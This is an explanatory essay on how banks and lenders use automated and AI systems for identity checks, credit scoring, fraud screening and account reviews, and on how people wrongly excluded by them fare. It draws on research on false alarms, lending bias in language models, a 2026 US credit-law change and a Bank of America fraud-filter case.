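# AI systems as gatekeepers of economic access, and due process for people wrongly excluded

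## The four checks that control access to commerce

Banks, lenders, payment companies and online marketplaces decide who may hold an account, borrow, pay or sell. They now make many of these decisions with software that estimates how likely a person is to be an impostor, commit fraud or fail to repay. A gatekeeper is any such firm or system whose decision determines whether someone can use an account, credit, a payment service or a marketplace. The operator is the firm that deploys the system and sets its goals. The decision-subject is the person or business being judged, who did not choose the system and cannot instruct it. A wrongful exclusion is a refusal, freeze, closure or blacklisting that the facts about the decision-subject do not justify.

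How common such systems are depends on what one counts. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI of some kind. The share is lower for particular uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed respondents in 151 jurisdictions, found that 57% of financial firms had AI fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond and 54% had AI credit risk modelling, though a pilot may not affect real customers. Williamson (2024), in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center on behalf of its low-income clients*, complained that firms were rebranding as AI some models they had earlier described as simple automated systems. The distinction hardly matters to the person excluded, because a crude rule can exclude them as thoroughly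 as a sophisticated model.

### One customer, four checks

Take an invented customer, an upholsterer who works alone and wants a bank account for her trade.

The bank first has to establish who she is, a step the industry calls "know your customer", or KYC. She photographs her passport and her face. Software compares the two pictures, looks for signs of tampering, and checks her name and address against official records, commercial databases and sanctions lists. If the faces do not match, or if the databases contain too little information about her, the bank may turn her away.

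Some months later she asks to borrow £3,000 for an industrial sewing machine. The lender's model estimates the chance that she will default, using her application, her file at a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories) and perhaps her account transactions. The amount of human involvement in the decision varies. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's larger banks, asked 13 of them about this between May and August 2025. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks reported that credit models supported human decisions but sometimes automated small retail loans like the one she wants. In some cases, a person's only role was to explain the decision to a customer who asked.

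Then she starts paying suppliers, and each payment passes through fraud screening. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Mastercard's Consumer Fraud Risk. It sends the paying bank a risk signal during authorisation, before any money moves, so the bank can pause or block the transfer. The inputs to such systems include the amount, the payee and the device. Some also track how the customer uses the device, for instance whether she is typing the way she usually does.

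The last check, account review, continues for as long as the account is open. The bank watches for signs of money laundering, fraud or sanctions breaches. A run of cash deposits or a news story about somebody with her name can raise an alert. The bank may then ask her for documents, freeze the account or close it. It may also send the authorities a suspicious activity report, which it is not allowed to tell her about. *AI and de-banking* (2026), by Gherson, a British law firm that acts for people in this position, warns that the decision to freeze or close an account could itself be automatic. It gives no figures for how often that happens, and the banks in the ECB's workshops described investigators following up their fraud alerts, so fully automatic closure is better treated as a possibility than as the normal case.

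The upholsterer knows about the identity check and the loan decision because she asked for an account and a loan. Payment screening and account review happen without her asking, and she usually learns of them only when something stops working.

### From a score to an action

The four checks work in much the same way. The operator gathers data about a person or a payment, and a model reduces the data to a score. A score above a threshold the operator set in advance triggers a block, a refusal, a freeze, or a referral to staff. Many operators set two thresholds, so that staff see only the cases that score between them.

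In this example, the bank scores payments from 0 to 1,000, allows those below 700, and automatically blocks those above 900. The upholsterer uses a new phone to pay a new fabric supplier in Portugal a larger sum than she has ever sent. The payment scores 910, so the bank blocks it. The score means only that her payment resembles past payments that turned out to be fraudulent. Nobody at the bank has considered whether she is a fraudster.

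Where the threshold sits is a business decision, and a little arithmetic shows what drives it. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the operator's loss if it lets a fraud through, and *C* the operator's cost when it blocks an honest payment (a support call, a lost fee, perhaps a lost customer). Blocking is the cheaper choice when the expected loss from allowing the payment exceeds the expected cost of stopping it:

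*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *L* at £500 and *C* at £5, the bank should block the payment once the chance of fraud passes about 1%. Few operators can estimate these numbers so precisely, and they also have to consider regulators and their reputation. But *C* includes only the operator's own costs. If the upholsterer loses a week's work because of the blocked payment, her loss counts only as far as it affects the bank, for example if she complains or leaves.

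Fixed rules, which people write and can read, do part of this work. Examples are a match against a sanctions list and a cap on transfers from a newly registered phone. Machine learning does most of the ranking when many weak signals must be combined. The banks in the ECB workshops used well-established methods to detect fraud, such as gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. At that time, none of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. A model therefore stays the same until the bank retrains it, whereas the bank can move a threshold by changing one number.

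Language models are now used for the casework around the score. They work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by searching records and using other software. In May 2026 the banking-technology company FIS (2026) announced an agent for money-laundering alerts, built with the AI laboratory Anthropic. When a case opens, the agent is meant to gather the evidence from the bank's systems, compare the activity with known patterns of crime and bring the riskiest cases to an investigator, who still makes the decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first to use it, with wider release planned for the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes a ready-made "KYC screener" that assembles a customer's file, reviews the source documents and packages doubtful cases for compliance staff, again with users approving the output.

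These are sellers' accounts of what a product is for. The consultancy KPMG's claim that agents are eliminating 80 to 90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening is also a seller's account. If it is roughly right, many people who merely share a name with someone on a sanctions list stand to gain. Cases that the agent escalates are more worrying, because the investigator decides them using a file that the agent compiled. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial firms were adopting agents for some purpose, and 29% were still piloting them. FIS also plans agents for credit decisions, customer onboarding and fraud prevention. Together with the anti-money-laundering agent, these would put one supplier's technology behind all four checks.

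Many parties can contribute to a single refusal. The operator sets the goal and the threshold. A vendor may have built the model, although most of the ECB's banks had developed theirs in-house, often with outside risk engines or data. Data suppliers, such as credit bureaus and compliance databases, provide the inputs. Regulators tell the operator what it must check for and supervise how it does so. The decision-subject normally deals only with the operator, and the parties disagree about who is responsible for a mistake. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

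### What each kind of exclusion cuts off

"Locked out" can mean anything from a failed card payment to years without a bank account.

| Event | What it cuts off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | One payment; the account still works | Until the customer confirms it, retries or pays another way |
| Refusal | An account, loan or marketplace place that the person does not yet have | Until a new application succeeds, there or elsewhere |
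| Freeze | Use of the account and of the money in it | Until the operator or an authority lifts it, often with no date given |
| Closure | The relationship with that firm; the balance normally goes back to the customer | Usually for good |
| Entry on a shared fraud list | Potentially, services at every firm that consults the list | As long as the record stands, which can be years |

These events are harder to rank by severity than the table suggests. A closure is permanent, but the upholsterer can move her balance elsewhere and keep trading. A fortnight's freeze may do more damage, because her rent and fabric bill fall due while she can't reach her money. The events also tend to follow one another. A blocked payment can prompt a review, which can lead to a freeze and then a closure, and the bank may then add her to a shared list where other firms will find her name.

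### Why operators are tightening the checks

Reported fraud is rising. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion of that to fraud committed using the internet or other technology. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' reports separately, counted about $16 billion for the same year, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. Some victims presumably report to both agencies, so the two totals should not be added together. In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud, up 4%, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. Fraud is still a small share of payments. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026)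 puts it at roughly 1 payment in 10,000.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. These figures are probably too low. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, but victims lost more than $8 billion to investment scams overall, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Its report has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so the official count cannot yet show a trend.

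The evidence for growth comes from people closer to the industry. Jagtiani and colleagues report that wire fraud used to unfold over two or three days of emails, while attacks with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person) often finish in under 90 minutes. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, describe criminals opening accounts with deepfakes, invented identities and "selfie injections", in which the bank's software receives a fabricated image instead of the live camera picture. Both companies sell fraud detection, so they have a reason to emphasize the threat. But if a convincing face costs almost nothing to make, a selfie is weaker proof of identity than it was, and it makes sense for banks to ask for more. Jagtiani and colleagues want banks to deliberately slow risky payments so that staff have time to review them, which would also delay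 honest customers whose payments look risky.

Liability adds to this pressure. British figures separate unauthorised fraud, where a thief uses someone's card or account, from authorised push payment fraud, where the account holder is tricked into sending the money herself. UK Finance reported that unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million, while authorised push payment scams grew by 19%. These scams are hard to screen for because the bank has to doubt an instruction that its own customer gave, using the right phone and password. British rules now require banks to reimburse many of these victims, so a bank that fails to stop a scam may have to cover the loss. Banks returned £354.3 million to victims in 2025, or 61% of the losses, according to the compliance consultancy Neopay.

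In the arithmetic above, reimbursement raises *L*. A bank that bears only £50 of a £500 scam should block a payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 9%, while a bank that bears all £500 should block the same customer's payment at about 1%. UK Finance, the industry body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. That figure does not include honest payments that the same systems stopped.

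Duties against money laundering would keep the checks strict even if fraud losses fell. In the United States, according to KPMG's summary, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run a risk-based anti-money-laundering programme, identify their customers and comply with sanctions. FIS puts American institutions' spending on anti-money-laundering work at $35–40 billion a year. A laundered payment often has no victim to complain to the bank, so the bank fears that a supervisor will later ask why it let the money through. When a review leaves staff unsure about a small customer such as the upholsterer, closing her account removes that risk, and the bank loses only the modest income from one sole trader.

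## When refusing someone credit is an error

An upholsterer asks to borrow £3,000 for a sewing machine, and the lender refuses, saying that too many people with finances like hers default. She is sure she would have repaid. Both may be right, because they are judging the refusal by different standards.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines these standards exactly. The variable *Y* is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would default.

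- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the outcome, so the lender lends when *Y* = 1 and refuses when *Y* = 0. "Normatively" refers to the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is a good one.
- A decision is epistemically correct if it matches the odds. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her real features *x* (income, debts, years in business) repays, and let *τ* be the lender's threshold. The lender lends when *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
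- The actual decision relies on an estimated probability *p̂* and on recorded features *x̃*, and either may be wrong. The lender lends when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

A high number is good news here, the reverse of fraud screening.

### One applicant, three answers

Suppose the lender earns £300 in interest if the upholsterer repays and loses £2,700 if she defaults. The break-even calculation used for blocked payments gives 2,700 / (2,700 + 300), so the lender sets *τ* at 90%. People with her real features repay 93% of the time, and she herself would repay, so she should get the loan whether we judge by the odds or by the outcome. But the credit bureau has put another woman's unpaid phone contract in her file, so the model estimates her chance of repaying at 86% and the lender refuses.

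Now suppose that her file is accurate, but her business is only a year old and people with her features repay 87% of the time. The model correctly estimates 87%, and the lender refuses her again. Lending to 1,000 applicants like her would earn £261,000 in interest from the 870 who repay and lose £351,000 on the 130 who don't. The lender therefore follows its policy correctly when it refuses them all, including the 870 who would have repaid.

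In each row below she would have repaid and the lender refuses her, but the remedy differs.

| What lies behind the refusal | True chance of repayment, given her features | Lender's estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data: another person's debt in her file | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| Bad model: too few sole traders in the training data | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Ordinary uncertainty: data and model are both sound | 87% | 87% | 90% |
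| Unjust policy: a higher bar for sole traders, without good reason | 93% | 93% | 97% |

Correcting her file would fix the wrong data, and retraining might fix the model. Neither would fix the unjust policy, because the lender measured her risk correctly but set too strict a threshold for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can object to a threshold on ethical grounds, but confine their analysis to factual mistakes.

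Refusals that result from ordinary uncertainty are the hard case. Calling them all wrongful seems too harsh, since nobody could have known which 870 people would repay. Yet a lender should not be cleared just because it followed the odds, since the odds depend on which information it chose to collect. If the upholsterer has a year of signed orders from a hotel chain, people with both her finances and those orders might repay 96% of the time. The model had no field for that kind of evidence, but it can be grounds for overturning a refusal.

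### The mistakes a lender never sees

A lender loses money and records a default when it approves someone who doesn't repay, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it records only the refusal. The lender's own decisions therefore determine which outcomes it can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) illustrates the scale using public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those ended in default. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants (86%) would have repaid. Nearly half of the applications came from people with credit scores below 660, none of whom got a loan. A model trained on the loans will still estimate the default risk of someone who scored 600, but the lender has no borrowers with scores that low to check the estimate against.

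A credit model can agree with past rejections even when both are wrong. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, fitted a model to approved applicants and then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model classed 256 of them as high-risk and none as low-risk, which the study took as a sign that the rejections were not arbitrary. But none of the 264 had a loan to repay, so the result shows only that the model's ratings match the earlier decisions.

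Lenders have long used reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using the estimates to correct the model. The estimates depend on an assumption, such as that refused people would default as often as accepted people with similar records. That is doubtful if the bank refused them because it had reason to expect a default. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default. Its author co-wrote an earlier study that applied such a correction, but now argues that the data can't identify the bias it was meant to correct. The bank's repayment records would be the same whether 5% or 40% of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

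A lender could instead get the missing information by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example above, each loan to someone with an 87% chance of repaying costs the lender £90 on average, so 400 of them would cost about £36,000. The lender could then estimate the group's default rate to within about 3 percentage points. If it divided the sample equally among ten kinds of applicant, with 40 loans each, the margin for each kind would be about 10 points. The lender would have to wait for the loans to end, and some borrowers would get a default on their record that they would have avoided if refused. Even then, the lender would learn roughly what share of its refusals were mistaken, but not which ones.

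### Why a thin file makes a score noisier

A thin credit file holds few loans or only a few years of history. Suppose that three quarters of applicants repay 95% of the time and the rest repay 55% of the time. With full files, a lender can tell the two groups apart and approve the first. With thin files, it can't, so it gives every applicant the average repayment estimate, 85%. If it requires at least 90%, it refuses them all. Each refusal is correct given the information in the file, but most of these applicants would have qualified with full files.

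Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters in American mortgages, using credit records for 50 million people. They first had to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One method was to look at these applicants' other debts, such as car loans, since people who default on those also tend to default on mortgages. Another was to look at loans made just before regulators examine banks' lending to local communities, when banks lend more freely. The extra borrowers' repayment shows how people near the cut-off perform.

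*How Costly Is Noise?*, a 2021 paper by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants. They measured this by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference. Thin files and other differences in the credit data explained about half of it. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the disparities in approval rates by up to half.

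Blattner and Nelson concluded that better prediction technology could not fix the problem. However, the machine-learning model in *Credit Scores*, a 2024 working paper, improved accuracy for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better. Both findings can be true, since a better model can help a group even if its scores remain less precise than those of other groups.

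More recent evidence suggests modest gains. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared models on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. At a maximum default risk of 3%, a traditional model approved 65.2% of consumers. Machine learning added 2.5 percentage points, and combining it with bank-account data added 3.0. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One supported the publication. The sample contained too few people with thin files to measure the benefit to them precisely. Bank-account data should help these people most, so the average may understate what the data could do for someone like the upholsterer.

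Noise in credit scores is only one reason that groups fare differently. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and tested the scores for bias in two ways. The first test found that, among people with no serious delinquency (a payment at least 90 days late) over the next four years, Black people had scores 71 points lower on average than white people. If lenders apply a single cut-off, they are therefore more likely to refuse Black people who would repay than white people who would. The second test compared people aged 35 to 42 who all had a score of 650. Over the next four years, 61% of the Black people and 47% of the white people fell delinquent, so the score understated the difference in risk.

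Both results can hold at once because, when two groups repay at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly. A lender that tried to estimate the odds of repayment more accurately might even widen the gap in approvals. Bakker and colleagues conclude that only closing the gap in repayment itself would remove both biases. More than a decade of income data explained just 30% of that gap, and they trace much of the rest to where people grew up. Closing it may be the right long-run answer, but that does little for an applicant refused today who would have repaid.

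### Language models as underwriters

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that language models are not a standard tool for scoring credit on their own and usually predict default less well than established models. Lenders are still interested in them because they can extract information from text that a conventional scorecard cannot use.

Researchers test these models by submitting the same application twice and changing only a cue to the applicant's race. If the answers differ, something other than the applicant's finances changed the decision. This method avoids the missing-outcome problem because researchers don't need to know who would have repaid, but it cannot show which answer was right.

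The racial disparities measured in AI lending decisions depend heavily on the model and the cue. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on real mortgage applications, varying the stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated applicants. With full financial details in the prompt, the models quoted Black applicants interest rates 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher. When the only cue was which university the applicant had attended, the difference fell to between 0.01 and 0.16 percentage points.

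In 2026, however, Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, compared 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in a racially associated name and found no difference in approval rates. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran 2,500 synthetic loan applications through seven models. Five models approved women more often, by up to 3 percentage points, and two favoured minority applicants, by up to 6. The models mostly didn't mention gender or minority status in their written reasoning, so a lender who read it would usually have missed these differences.

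A November 2026 audit suggests that small newer models still have the problem. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) copied 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and changed the location on each copy to a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Three of the four models refused the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

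The prompts contained no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. The models were also much smaller than those a lender would probably use. The 20-point gap is therefore weak evidence about lending at actual banks, but it does show that a model can produce large racial disparities without receiving an applicant's race.

The fourth model, from Mistral, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Where it refused both versions of a New York application, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of their copies. "Other" gives an applicant very little to dispute, unlike a claim about her debts. The finance-tuned model cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, though its prompt contained no credit history.

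Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. Bowen and colleagues eliminated the approval gap in their test by instructing the model to "use no bias". Agarwal and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to disregard neighbourhood demographics, and its average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. When they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1. A lender would have to test each combination of model and instruction before relying on it, and test again after changing either.

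### The 2026 change to American credit law

Whether lenders are liable for unintended disparities is now disputed in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977 the regulation recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact, under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

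The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or use a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for one, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. But the Bureau holds that the ECOA does not apply if a model refuses more people in Hispanic neighbourhoods and nobody intended it. Lenders must still give applicants reasons for a refusal.

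The Bureau concluded that the statute's text does not provide for disparate-impact claims, and that matching the regulation to the statute matters more than people's reliance on the old reading. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), argues that the text supports the old reading. The ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and NCLC argues that the Supreme Court relied on similar language when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. Congress has since amended the ECOA several times without removing the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down.

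The legal argument reflects a disagreement about what causes the disparities. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. Supporters of the rule can argue from this finding that lenders who measure risk accurately should not be liable for differences they did not create, while opponents can argue that a ban on intentional discrimination would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

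The opponent has the stronger argument about applicants with thin files. The old test allowed some gaps, but it gave lenders a reason to look for a method that worked as well for them and excluded fewer people. For these applicants, bank-account data might be such a method. Lenders can still adopt it if it is profitable, but under the new rule they face less risk if they don't look.

Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, other loans secured by a home, and home improvement loans, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Act in 2015. Some states allow them for other kinds of credit. According to NCLC, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes. A court could also reject the Bureau's reading of the ECOA.

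If the upholsterer lived in the United States, the ECOA would cover her loan because it applies to business credit. The Fair Housing Act would not apply, since she is borrowing for a sewing machine and has not put up her home as security. Unless a court overrules the Bureau, her chance of challenging a neutral model with unequal effects across groups would depend on which state she lived in.

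## False alarms in fraud screening: frozen and closed accounts

Because fraud is so rare, even a good fraud model raises far more false alarms (legitimate customers or payments flagged as fraudulent) than true ones. A bank often finds out that it has blocked an honest payment because the customer calls to ask what went wrong, whereas a lender almost never finds out that it has refused a good borrower.

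### Why a good model mostly flags honest customers

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest payments | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All payments | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

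Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, or about 8%. The model clears 99% of honest payments, but there are so many honest payments that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the detected frauds by eleven to one.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all payments that really are fraudulent), *r* the share of frauds that the model flags, and *f* the share of honest payments that it flags. Then

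share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

People can easily confuse *f* with the share of flags that are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1% for this model, even though 92% of the payments it flags are legitimate.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The Central Bank of Ireland put fraud at roughly 1 payment in 10,000, a tenth of the rate assumed here. At that rate, the same model would flag 90 frauds and 9,999 honest payments, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. To return to 8%, the bank would have to cut *f* from 1% to 0.1% without missing any more fraud.

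The bank can also move the threshold, which reduces one type of error but increases the other. The figures below are invented, and the second row repeats the example above.

| Flag payments scoring above | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 700 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 800 | 700 | 300 | 1,998 | 26% |
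| 900 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

With the same costs as before, £500 for a missed fraud and £5 for a false alarm, lowering the threshold from 800 to 700 saves £100,000 in fraud losses and adds about £40,000 in false-alarm costs. Lowering it again to 600 saves only another £25,000 and adds about £100,000 in false-alarm costs. A bank that counts only its own costs should therefore choose 700 from these four thresholds, even though more than nine in ten flags at that threshold are wrong.

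A better model can reduce both errors at once. KPMG claims that agents eliminate 80 to 90% of false positives in sanctions screening. The same reduction here would leave between 999 and 1,998 false alarms. Between 31% and 47% of flags would then be correct, assuming the agents never dismissed a real fraud.

Few published figures are available for comparison, and those are rough. The Phuket Express' *Thai banks and central bank hold urgent meeting* (2025) reported that Thailand had suspended more than 1 million bank accounts since July of that year, perhaps as many as 3 million, and had confirmed that 177,000 accounts were used to launder stolen money. If all the confirmed accounts were among those suspended, between 6% and 18% of the suspensions had been confirmed as correct. The 8% in the example falls within that range, but the comparison is weak because Thai authorities found the accounts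 by tracing money rather than scoring payments, and some of the unconfirmed accounts may also have been used for laundering.

### How an alert becomes a freeze or a closure

If staff spent five minutes on each of the 10,890 flags, they would need about 900 hours. The bank therefore has to rank the flags, automate what it can and give staff the rest. Even so, in *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, the chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale estimates that 17,000 to 20,000 people assess compliance alerts for banks in Paris alone. He argues that these reviewers protect customers and keep errors down.

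Time pressure encourages banks to freeze accounts before investigating. A Bank of Thailand official quoted in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) said that victims take about 20 hours on average to realise they have been scammed and report it, by which time the criminals have moved the money on. A bank that waits may lose the money for good. Once the bank has frozen the account, only the customer is under pressure to resolve the case quickly.

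Repeated alerts make a customer look more suspicious, sometimes without good reason. Suppose that 1 customer in 1,000 is a fraudster, and that an alert flags 90% of fraudsters and 1% of everyone else. After one alert, the chance that the customer is a fraudster is 8%. A second alert raises it to 89%, but only if the two alerts are independent. Suppose instead that an upholsterer pays in her cash takings every month, and the same deposits set off both alerts. The second alert then adds no information, and the chance is still 8%. An investigator who only counts the alerts in her file could easily miss that both came from the same deposits.

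Banks also lose little by dropping a customer. Suppose the bank earns £100 from the upholsterer's account and fears a £50,000 penalty if she turns out to be laundering money. By the same break-even rule that banks can apply to payments, closing her account saves money on average once the chance of laundering passes 0.2%, so the bank would benefit financially even if it closed 400 innocent customers' accounts for every launderer's. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they don't want to be blamed if a laundering case emerges later.

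Customers do not always get their money back promptly when a bank closes their account. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and that he was still trying to get the money out 18 months later. He is suing the bank.

Screening for payment fraud and monitoring for money laundering both produce false alarms. A bank can estimate what share of its fraud flags are right, but it mostly can't do this for laundering alerts. Customers who lose money to fraud complain, and customers whose payments the bank blocks can confirm that they made them. The bank seldom gets such feedback on laundering alerts. It may never hear whether a suspicious activity report was justified, and closing an account, like refusing a loan, prevents it from seeing what the customer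 would have done next.

### The Bank of America fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America had contracts with 12 American states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. The pandemic brought millions of new claimants and a great deal of fraud. Thieves emptied the accounts of legitimate recipients. Other criminals obtained benefits fraudulently, spent them, and then reported their own spending as theft to get a refund from the bank, which ABC7 News called "double-dipping". California's cards were easier to copy than the bank's other debit cards because they had a magnetic stripe and no chip.

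American law requires banks to investigate reported thefts in good faith, normally within ten business days, and puts the burden on them to show that the customer authorised the payment. Until late September 2020, the bank's staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's habits, look at cash-machine footage or contact the customer. After a surge of claims that summer, the bank replaced this work with an automated fraud filter.

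The fullest public account is the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The filter had three indicators. From 28 September 2020, if a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, did no further investigation and froze the account. (For about two months that autumn the freezes failed to take effect. The bank imposed them in mid-December, once it had noticed.)

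The bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would catch honest people. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB found that the bank used the filter to deny about 188,000 claims, wrongly concluding that no error had occurred. The bank also applied the filter to old claims in California and took back more than 11,000 credits it had told customers were permanent.

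One of the indicators explains much of the damage. Every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal triggered it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). The filter therefore flagged all of these claims, true and false, and did nothing to distinguish customers who had been robbed from those making false claims. In the formula above, this means *r* = *f* = 1, so the share of flags that are right is just *b*, the share of these claims that were false to begin with.

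Kuang Ting Chong reported a $1,000 theft in July 2020, and in September the bank told him that his refund was permanent. The bank reversed the refund on 4 October, overdrawing his account, and his next benefit payments went towards that debt. He got the $1,000 back in December, after he sued. Candace Koole lost $8,760. The bank's letter rejecting her claim was dated the day after she made it, and her account stayed frozen for 77 days. Azuri Moon, who lost $1,800, spent about eleven hours on the phone before he could file a claim, and his account was frozen for 91 days. This is the plaintiffs' version of events, as the court summarised it.

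Customers had to challenge a rejected claim and a frozen account through separate procedures. The rejection letter told them they could ask the bank to reconsider, by phone or in writing. The only reason it gave was that the bank believed "the account or the claim have been the subject of fraud or suspicious activity", and it did not mention the freeze. To get a freeze lifted, Californians generally had to verify their identity again with the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank was in contact with the department every week that summer but did not warn it that the freezes were coming.

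The CFPB found that, until March 2021, customers could avoid the state department only by complaining of particular hardship through an elected representative, a legal aid group, a lawyer or the media, and only if the complaint reached the bank's executives. Most people who had just lost their jobs presumably could not arrange that. Some customers missed bills while they waited, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

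On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped all transactions, but customers could lift it by proving their identity to the bank directly. The bank kept using the filter until June, when a federal court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering the filter's results when investigating Californians' claims.

The CFPB's July 2022 order prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank had to consider all relevant information, including its own records, and let Californians verify their identity directly with the bank, including at its branches. These terms covered only unemployment benefit cards, so they did not stop the bank from using a similar filter on ordinary current accounts.

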